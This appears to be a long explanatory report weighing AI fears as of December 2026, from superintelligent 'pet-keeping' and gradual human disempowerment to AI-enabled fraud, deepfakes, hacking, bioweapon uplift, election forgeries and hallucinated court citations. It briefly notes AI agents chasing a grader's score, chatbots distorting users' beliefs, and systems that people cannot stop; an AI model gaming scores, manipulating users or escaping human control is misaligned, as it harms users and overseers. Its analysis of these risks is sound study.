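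People keep pets partly because they enjoy the company. Humans evolved in groups, and their babies need years of care. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested in 1943 that babies' large eyes and round faces make people want to look after them, and that young animals with the same features have the same effect. People also kept dogs for hunting and guarding. AI systems have no such ancestry, and a model can do everything its developers train it to do without wanting company.

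Some models talk as if they were fond of people, because they learned from human writing. A company can also train a companion chatbot to keep its users talking, which gives the system some use for human company. But this training rewards holding users' attention, which a chatbot can do without feeding or housing them like pets.

A powerful system that was indifferent to people would have no reason to keep them as pets. Pets take up land, food and energy, and Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maker would have other uses for all three. An obedient system could not keep its owners as pets either, because they could tell it to stop. Even if it cooked for them and cleaned up after them, it would be following their orders, as a servant does.

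For people to become pets, several things would have to be true together:

1. AI systems can overrule people, and people cannot take that power back.
2. The systems value having people alive and well.
3. They place little value on letting people run their own lives.
4. They stay that way for a long time.

The second and third conditions are an odd combination, but they could occur together. Developers try to make models look after users' welfare, and they might only partly succeed. A system that had learned to keep people safe and content, but not to let them take risks, might treat them as a careful owner treats a cat that lives near a busy road. Williamson's robots in *With Folded Hands* treat people in much the same way. But training could go wrong in many other ways, and nobody has given a reason to expect this one.

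The fear of becoming pets, taken literally, is a myth as of December 2026. The serious part of the fear is the first condition, which would matter no matter how the machines felt about people.

### Why a kind master is still a master

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks what would be wrong with living as a machine's pet, which he treats as the best case. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it looks after people's interests. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that people would be unfree even if this worked.

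The argument depends on what freedom is. On one common view, known as negative liberty, a person is free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. A slave whose master never gives an order would then be free. Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition (which has nothing to do with the American party), disagrees, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. Pettit calls this *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

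- it has the capacity to interfere
- it can do so on an arbitrary basis
- the interference affects certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever interferes to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A tax office interferes with people when it takes their money, but in a democracy that works well it doesn't dominate them, because it has to follow laws that they can challenge in court and change through elections. Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers have to justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop them, as a last resort by overthrowing them.

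| Who has the power | Can it interfere? | Can people contest and stop it? | Does it dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind slave owner | Yes | No | Yes |
| A well-run democratic government | Yes | Yes, through courts and elections | No |
| A bank's AI agent that staff can switch off | Yes, in customers' accounts | Yes, if the bank answers to its customers | No |
| A friendly superintelligence that nobody can stop | Yes | No | Yes, according to Sparrow |

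Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". In a free society, people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. Sparrow thinks people would fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would dominate people even if it were built to serve them. If it interfered only for their own good, it would be a benevolent dictator, and people would still depend on its goodwill. A stronger objection is that the system could ask people what they want and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But people worry about whether a superintelligence would be friendly because it could defeat any attempt to restrain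 it. It would therefore be listening to people by choice, and it could stop.

Sparrow admits that the republican idea of freedom is stretched to its limits if developers can guarantee that the system will never want to harm people. But he argues that people would still be subject to its will, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To keep people free, developers would have to make it incapable of acting against them, presumably by making it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and is unsure whether a system with them would count as an agent. Making its goals permanent would also lock in any mistakes, such as a view of people's interests that differs from their own.

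This last answer is the least convincing. A dam could drown the town below it, but it does not dominate the town, because it makes no choices. A system that could not want to harm people would be more like the dam, and people would have more reason to worry about whoever designed it than about the system itself.

Pettit's theory has a more general problem too. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that a large enough group of neighbours could always overpower any one person. If the mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Republican theorists can reply that scattered neighbours are not a single agent. That reply would not apply to a superintelligence, which could act at once, so Simpson's objection weakens Sparrow's argument less than it weakens Pettit's theory.

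Some people would gladly give up some freedom for a cure for cancer. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, but he wants them to recognise what they would be giving up. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real possibility, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He has no firm opinion on how likely superintelligence is, so his argument should not make anyone expect it sooner. It does imply that losing control of the machines would not be a happy ending, even if they turned out to be kind.

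### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of their affairs without a superintelligence or a revolt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through small improvements in AI, as machines replace people in one role after another. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they need people, which is easy to overlook because no country has ever been able to do without its population.

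Companies need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend the money on things they want. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Roughly 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, although some other measures show a decline since about 2000. If AI does most of the work, less money reaches households, and companies have less reason to make what households need. A company that insists on human staff may lose out to a rival that uses AI, which works around the clock and comes without payroll taxes or a minimum wage. And if students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, companies will have fewer trained people to hire and more reason to use AI.

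Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has historically given rulers a motive to educate their citizens and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live largely off income such as oil money and can give their citizens less attention. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. If machines also did its policing, it would no longer depend on officers who could refuse an order.

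Culture also depends on people to spread its ideas. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems produced and passed on most ideas. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of instructions could later bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

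In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state works. They still vote, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this situation to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. If anything, people would be worse off than cattle, because farmers feed cattle to sell them, while people would no longer be worth anything to the system. The researchers think it could end in extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

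### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people noticed they were losing influence and tried to stop it, the companies gaining from AI would use their wealth to sway politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They also doubt that one institution can make up for people's loss of influence over another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would go hungry, but citizens would depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer need their work or taxes.

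Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this picture too mechanical. He credits the scenario with taking politics, culture and the economy seriously, but objects that all its feedback loops make the danger worse. Societies in the scenario slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to great upheavals. Their response also depends on what they expect. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off strikes, bans or serious conflict well before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

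The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and explain why they expect it to fail. But they argue from incentives and don't estimate how strong the resistance would be. Some resistance already exists. Since 2018, EU law has given people the right, with exceptions, to refuse to let a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. Even when an exception applies, they can often demand that a person review the decision. Pettit's theory calls for this sort of contestation. Resistance makes the outcome less predictable but doesn't make it safe, because it may come too late or turn violent.

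The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Many countries also look after pensioners, who do little paid work, although pensioners vote and have children who work. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive when a government depends much less on its citizens economically, but no government has yet been able to do without nearly all its people.

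A more hopeful objection is that AI could strengthen people's position. If everyone had a loyal, capable assistant, they could ask it to explain a complicated law or warn them when they were losing influence. But companies and governments would have loyal assistants too, and assistants that each serve their own user well can still together produce a result that no user wanted. For example, if every company's AI correctly advises it to replace its staff, the combined effect may be bad for the customers they share.

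### Are people already handing over judgement?

There is good evidence that people defer to AI even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the study measures how much doctors trusted the system, not how often they make such mistakes at work.

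People may also lose skills that they stop using. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28% of the time before the clinics introduced the system and 22% of the time afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a change in patients might explain part of the drop.

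*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot for cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 severe cases daily. Severe cases were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, and they became more frequent over time. Users also tended to rate such conversations more highly, so a company that trains its models on user ratings could make the problem worse.

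Politicians have also started to consult AI. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and drew sharp criticism at home. A person who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, and the reaction suggests that voters were watching. Human oversight of AI is harder to protect. Kulveit and colleagues expected people to need AI to check other AI systems' decisions, and this has already happened in the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

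These examples show that individuals rely on AI, sometimes too much, but not that institutions have stopped serving people because they no longer need them as much. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as AI's share of the economy, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major company decisions they make.

As of December 2026, relative disempowerment is a serious fear. Its early steps need only existing systems, and people are taking some of them. Absolute disempowerment is much more speculative, because machines would have to replace nearly all human work and every attempt at resistance would have to fail, probably over many years. People would have far more time to respond than in a sudden takeover, but they might find it harder to agree on when to start.

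## What harm do people do with AI?

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, more Americans worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so. There is also better evidence of misuse than of most other feared harms, because fraudsters, hackers and abusers already use AI, and there are victims and police statistics to study.

### What AI adds to a crime

A con artist who writes to strangers has to invent a plausible story, write well in the victim's language and patiently answer every reply. An AI model can do all of this for very little money. In a 2024 experiment, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked on the link. Ordinary junk mail got clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails that human experts had tailored to each person got clicks from 54%, as did emails that AI had researched and written by itself.

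The AI was no more convincing than the experts, but it was much cheaper. Suppose a tailored email costs $20 of an expert's time or five cents of computing (both figures are invented). A fraudster with $1,000 could email 50 people using the expert or 20,000 using AI. If 54% of recipients clicked either way, the expert would get 27 clicks and the AI 10,800.

AI matters less where an older method was already easy and worked well. Anyone who wants to smear a politician can put a false caption on an old photograph, and a better forgery may add little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the word *uplift* for the harm people do with AI beyond what they would have done without it, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same operation would have gone without AI.

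### Fraud and impersonation

Criminals have long phoned grandparents and pretended to be grandchildren in trouble. With AI, they can now clone the grandchild's voice as well. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington and colleagues, listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised an artificial voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

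A video call no longer proves who someone is. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud until joining a video call with what appeared to be the officer and several colleagues. They were all AI-generated fakes, and the employee sent the criminals about $25 million in 15 transfers.

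The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first reported separately on AI in its 2025 figures. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. The centre received about a million complaints that year, with total losses of $20.877 billion, so AI featured in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists the usual methods, including fake social media profiles, cloned voices, and forged identity documents and videos of public figures or loved ones.

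The average complaint that mentioned AI involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes fraud twice as profitable. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to cause large losses with or without AI.

The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and many victims probably never learn that a voice or photograph was AI-generated. But the figures could also overstate what AI caused, since some of these frauds would have worked without it. Total losses rose by 26%, or about $4.3 billion, in 2025. Even if all the recorded AI frauds happened only because of AI, they would explain only about a fifth of that increase.

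Fraud with AI is a serious fear as of December 2026, because every step of it has happened many times. When a caller imitates a grandchild, the best protection is to hang up and call the grandchild back on a number already known, which works even if the imitation is too good to spot.

### Sexual deepfakes

People could paste a face onto a naked body decades ago, but a convincing result took skill. A "nudification" app can make a fake nude in a few seconds from an ordinary photograph of someone in clothes. Most deepfakes have been sexual from the start. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were pornography made without the consent of the people shown, nearly all of whom were women.

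Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a 2024 paper, and 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. Young people may be at greater risk. The child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said it had happened to them. Both surveys miss victims who don't know the images exist or are unwilling to report them.

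Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that it had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones. Grok's maker, xAI, restricted the feature after an international outcry. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, found 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

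A sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even when everyone knows it is fake, unlike an AI impersonation of a bank manager, which does harm only if the victim believes it. Labels and detection software are therefore little help against sexual deepfakes. Schoolchildren have used such images to bully classmates, and blackmailers have used them to demand money.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned nudification apps, along with AI systems that produce images of child sexual abuse. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request.

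The EU ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It should make these apps harder to sell and advertise in Europe, but it will do less about models that people have already downloaded to their own computers. Still, many teenagers use whatever an app store or search engine offers them, so even a ban that determined abusers can avoid could prevent a good deal of harm. This fear is as serious as the fear of fraud, and AI has made a larger difference here than it has to fraud, since few of these abusers could have forged the images themselves.

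### Hacking

Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People chose the targets in these cases, unlike in the attack on Hugging Face, but AI agents often carried out much of each operation.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rewrite the software until they couldn't. Its members mostly adjusted the agents' instructions. Defenders could once slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, because building new ones took time and skill.

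Another group operated from Changsha, China, and included at least two undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organisations and used AI to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. In one month, a single automated process produced more than a dozen possible flaws. In another case, criminals broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, broke into a platform for managing political campaigns and took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions.

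The news site CyberScoop went a little beyond the evidence when it summed up the report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which it says are not typical, and it can examine only the misuse it catches on its own models. It also did not test how the same people would have managed without AI, so its view that such campaigns would until recently have needed many skilled operators is an expert judgement rather than a measurement.

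In an earlier analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous attackers now stand out by how well they organise AI to carry out many steps, rather than by their technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) notes that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malicious software. But many of the break-ins in the September report still began with a stolen password or access key.

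### The PHP alarm

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency updates for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that government agencies, media organisations and others took services offline while they prepared to update, which means that much of the apparent damage was a precaution.

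AI can make old software bugs urgent by helping people exploit them. Every large program has known bugs that seemed harmless when someone first looked at them. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 and left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to help turn such bugs into working attacks, and reported them to the PHP Foundation. Headlines credited AI with finding the flaws, although people had done part of the work.

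Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers first tried to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the updates, and that "mass activity" began shortly after the updates. But the feared wave of break-ins did not follow. Late that month, SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, and Whittaker wrote on 30 October that website owners had largely averted mass hacks. The reports are compatible if most of the activity was failed attempts, which is likely when many servers have just been updated.

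By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the security industry had overreacted. A low number of attacks can't settle this, because the alarm may have prevented more. Servers that nobody updated would be a better test, and Arghire notes that many still run outdated versions of PHP. If attackers broke into large numbers of these, the alarm was justified, but if they left most of them alone, the flaws were probably harder to exploit than people feared.

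### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and people quickly blamed AI. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a warning that the theft was the start of a wave of AI attacks. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

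Binance published its own account on 3 November. The table is based on summaries in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who did what in his team. | None reported |
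| September | A fake recruiter interviewed a second engineer and gave him a coding test that contained malicious software. | None reported |
| 20 October | From the second engineer's computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to reach the computers of the first engineer and a third one. | Binance's own tool |
| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the system that approves transfers. | None reported |

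In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, says every step of the hack was classic apart from the AI tool. "None of it required a model," he said. The new element was the victim's AI tool, rather than any AI the attacker had. Segal sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a financial interest in how companies think about fake interviews, but Binance's account supports him.

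Binance's account does not rule out that the thieves used AI. They could have used it to write the malicious software or invent the recruiter's company, and a victim might not be able to tell. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, concedes that there is no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but infers from its speed that the thieves at least used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence, because an ordinary script can empty five wallets of one currency within four minutes, as the attackers did. The thousands of transfers that followed looked automated, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, but programmers could automate transfers long before they had AI.

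The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. The thieves spent five months preparing, mostly to fool a few employees. If companies treat this as an AI attack, they may buy AI defences but still let engineers run a stranger's code on work computers. They may also overlook the AI tools they have installed, which can give an intruder access to whatever the tools can reach.

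### Biological weapons

A biological attack could kill far more people than any fraud or hack, but carrying one out takes more than information. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and its biological attacks in the early 1990s still failed. Sauvik Das, the professor who doubts that AI could take over, told ABC11 he sees a real risk that AI will "drastically lower the barrier for bad actors". Researchers have tested this by giving some novices AI and others only the internet.

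AI helps a lot with planning for biological weapons and with biology problems done at a computer. In a small 2025 trial by Anthropic, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The models often did better alone, so the novices were not making full use of them.

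AI made much less difference in a laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models, with some safety filters turned off, as well as the internet. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

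The group with AI did get further on average. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and 69% of its members kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Beginners also could not always tell when a model had given them a wrong genetic sequence.

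The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also did not test trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and might gain more from a good one, and the models it used are now more than a year old. But a real attempt would be harder, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or combine the steps into a single project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped pay for the study, though the researchers say it had no authority over the design.

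Even modest help from AI matters when the possible loss is so large. Suppose 100 people a year seriously tried to cause an epidemic, each with a 0.1% chance of success. On average, one would succeed every ten years. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, there would be one success about every seven years, and at 2.62 times, about every four. The starting figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. AI might also increase the number of people who try.

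The fear that AI could help someone cause an epidemic is serious as of December 2026. The steps by which it could happen are clear, models are improving, and a single success could kill millions. However, nobody is known to have done so, and the best laboratory evidence suggests that AI gives beginners modest help.

### Did AI disinformation swing elections?

In January 2024, at the start of a year in which about half the world's adults could vote, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years and warned that AI would make it worse. For a falsehood to change an election result, someone has to make it convincing, enough voters have to see it and believe it, and enough of them have to change their vote because of it.

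People have already used AI to fake politicians' voices during elections. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The political consultant behind the call had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Biden still won the primary. In Slovakia, two days before the 2023 election, a forged recording circulated in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost. The race was already close, and nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, though some commentators called this the first election decided by a deepfake.

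Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 AI forgeries and similar items that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and no evidence that they affected the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University studied 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

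Propaganda already works without AI. Josh Goldstein and colleagues had some Americans read articles from real foreign influence campaigns and others read articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 47% of those who read the real propaganda agreed with its main claim, compared with 44% of those who read GPT-3's version and 24% of those who read neither. A government that already employs writers would save money by switching to AI, but its articles would not necessarily persuade more people.

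Chatbots may be able to sway voters through conversation. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

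These effects are large for politics, but the volunteers had agreed to discuss politics with a machine for several minutes, and most voters would ignore a stranger's chatbot. Many already use a commercial chatbot, though, so a company that gave its own a political slant could reach far more people than a forger could.

The prediction that forgeries would decide elections has failed so far. The fear is not a myth, because the steps are possible and a few hundred votes can decide a close race, but as of December 2026 the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for fraud. Most of the evidence on election forgeries comes from before 2026, when forgeries were cruder. Politicians can also benefit from the fear. In experiments by Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues, politicians regained some support by dismissing true written reports of a scandal as fake, but not when there was a video.

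### Defenders have the same tools

AI can help defenders at least as much as attackers when one repair protects everybody. Popular AI notes that AI also helped to test the fixes for PHP. A developer can use AI to find a flaw in a program before any attacker does, and website owners then only need to install the update. But each owner decides whether to install it, and AI now helps criminals work out an attack from a published fix faster.

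Defence is harder when attackers can keep trying. According to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), Binance used more than 100 models and stopped 22.9 million scam attempts between early 2025 and early 2026. The exchange also says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the FBI is right about who was behind the theft, one more North Korean attack succeeded and cost Binance $6.3 billion. Partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of that by 3 November.

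AI can do less for people whom a fake has already harmed. Software can find and remove copies of a sexual deepfake, but it can't make a victim's classmates forget the picture. In biology, AI can help design a vaccine in days, but companies still need months to test and manufacture it while an infection spreads. It is therefore better to prevent an attack than to respond to one. For example, companies that make DNA to order could check what their customers are buying.

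Some of the most useful defences need no AI. Segal says that programmers can remove the danger of a fake coding test by running a stranger's code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards), even if nobody notices that the recruiter is a fraud. He also advises companies to promise not to punish employees who report falling for a fake test. Otherwise, an employee who suspects a trap may say nothing until the money has gone, because reporting it means admitting to having looked for another job on a work computer.

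## What harm do AI mistakes do?

A chatbot can give a voter the wrong deadline, and a benefits system can label an honest claimant a fraud, even when everyone involved is trying to help. Mistakes like these happen every day. People disagree about how much harm they do, and whether the humans who used to do the same work did any better.

### Why models get things wrong

A language model writes by producing likely words one after another. The result is usually true if the correct answer appears thousands of times in its training text, but if the answer appears once or not at all, the model can produce something that looks right and is false. For example, a model asked for a court ruling on an obscure point may make up a citation with two surnames, a year and a page number, because real citations have that form. Researchers call this *hallucination*.

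In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that the usual tests make the problem worse. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

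Models also fail on cases unlike those in their training. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained models to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the models often did worse on scans from hospitals not included in their training. The models could identify a scan's hospital almost perfectly. Pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the others, so identifying the hospital improved a model's score without making it better at detecting signs of pneumonia.

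Some AI errors mainly affect one group of people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They reported in 2018 that the programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The standard photograph collections of the time showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so a developer could get a good average score without noticing these errors.

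Even an accurate prediction can do harm if it predicts the wrong thing. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost to estimate how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier. They made up 17.7% of those it selected, and the researchers calculated that correcting the flaw would raise this to 46.5%. AI agents go wrong for a similar reason when they pursue an automatic grader's score instead of the task.

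### Why people miss the mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automatic system recommends without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students operate a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer that warned them of most events, and they missed 41% of the events it failed to warn them about. Students without the computer missed only 3% of the same events, although both groups had the same working instruments. The other typical mistake is to follow bad advice, as the radiologists did when they followed false suggestions about breast scans.

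People are less likely to check an answer that is written fluently. A person who is guessing often hesitates, but a chatbot's false answers usually read just like its true ones. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people had more confidence in a model's answer when its explanation was longer, even if the extra length did not make the answer more accurate.

Checking also takes time, and people use AI largely to save time. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that no lawyer knows every past case, so lawyers have to look up a citation to find out whether it is real. "Just do your job and read the cases," said Scott Schlegel, a judge on an American Bar Association task force on AI.

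### Invented court cases

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a claim against the airline Avianca, and filed a document citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side could not find them, the lawyers handed in copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, largely because they had defended the fakes instead of correcting them.

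Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, built a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It listed an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, often because they could not get a lawyer. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

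The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes this to better models and says there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He built a tool that checks citations, so he has no commercial reason to play down the problem.

The fall may be smaller than it looks, though. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, so the other 944 decisions date from earlier years. That is about 230 more than the database held at the end of 2025. Charlotin evidently finds many decisions months after judges write them, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow.

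The harm in each case is usually limited. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and where an entry gave an amount of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. But judges and opponents have to spend time looking for cases that don't exist, and a person without a lawyer can lose a claim. In an early case in Maine, the court dismissed the complaint of someone who had cited invented rulings and ordered them to pay legal costs.

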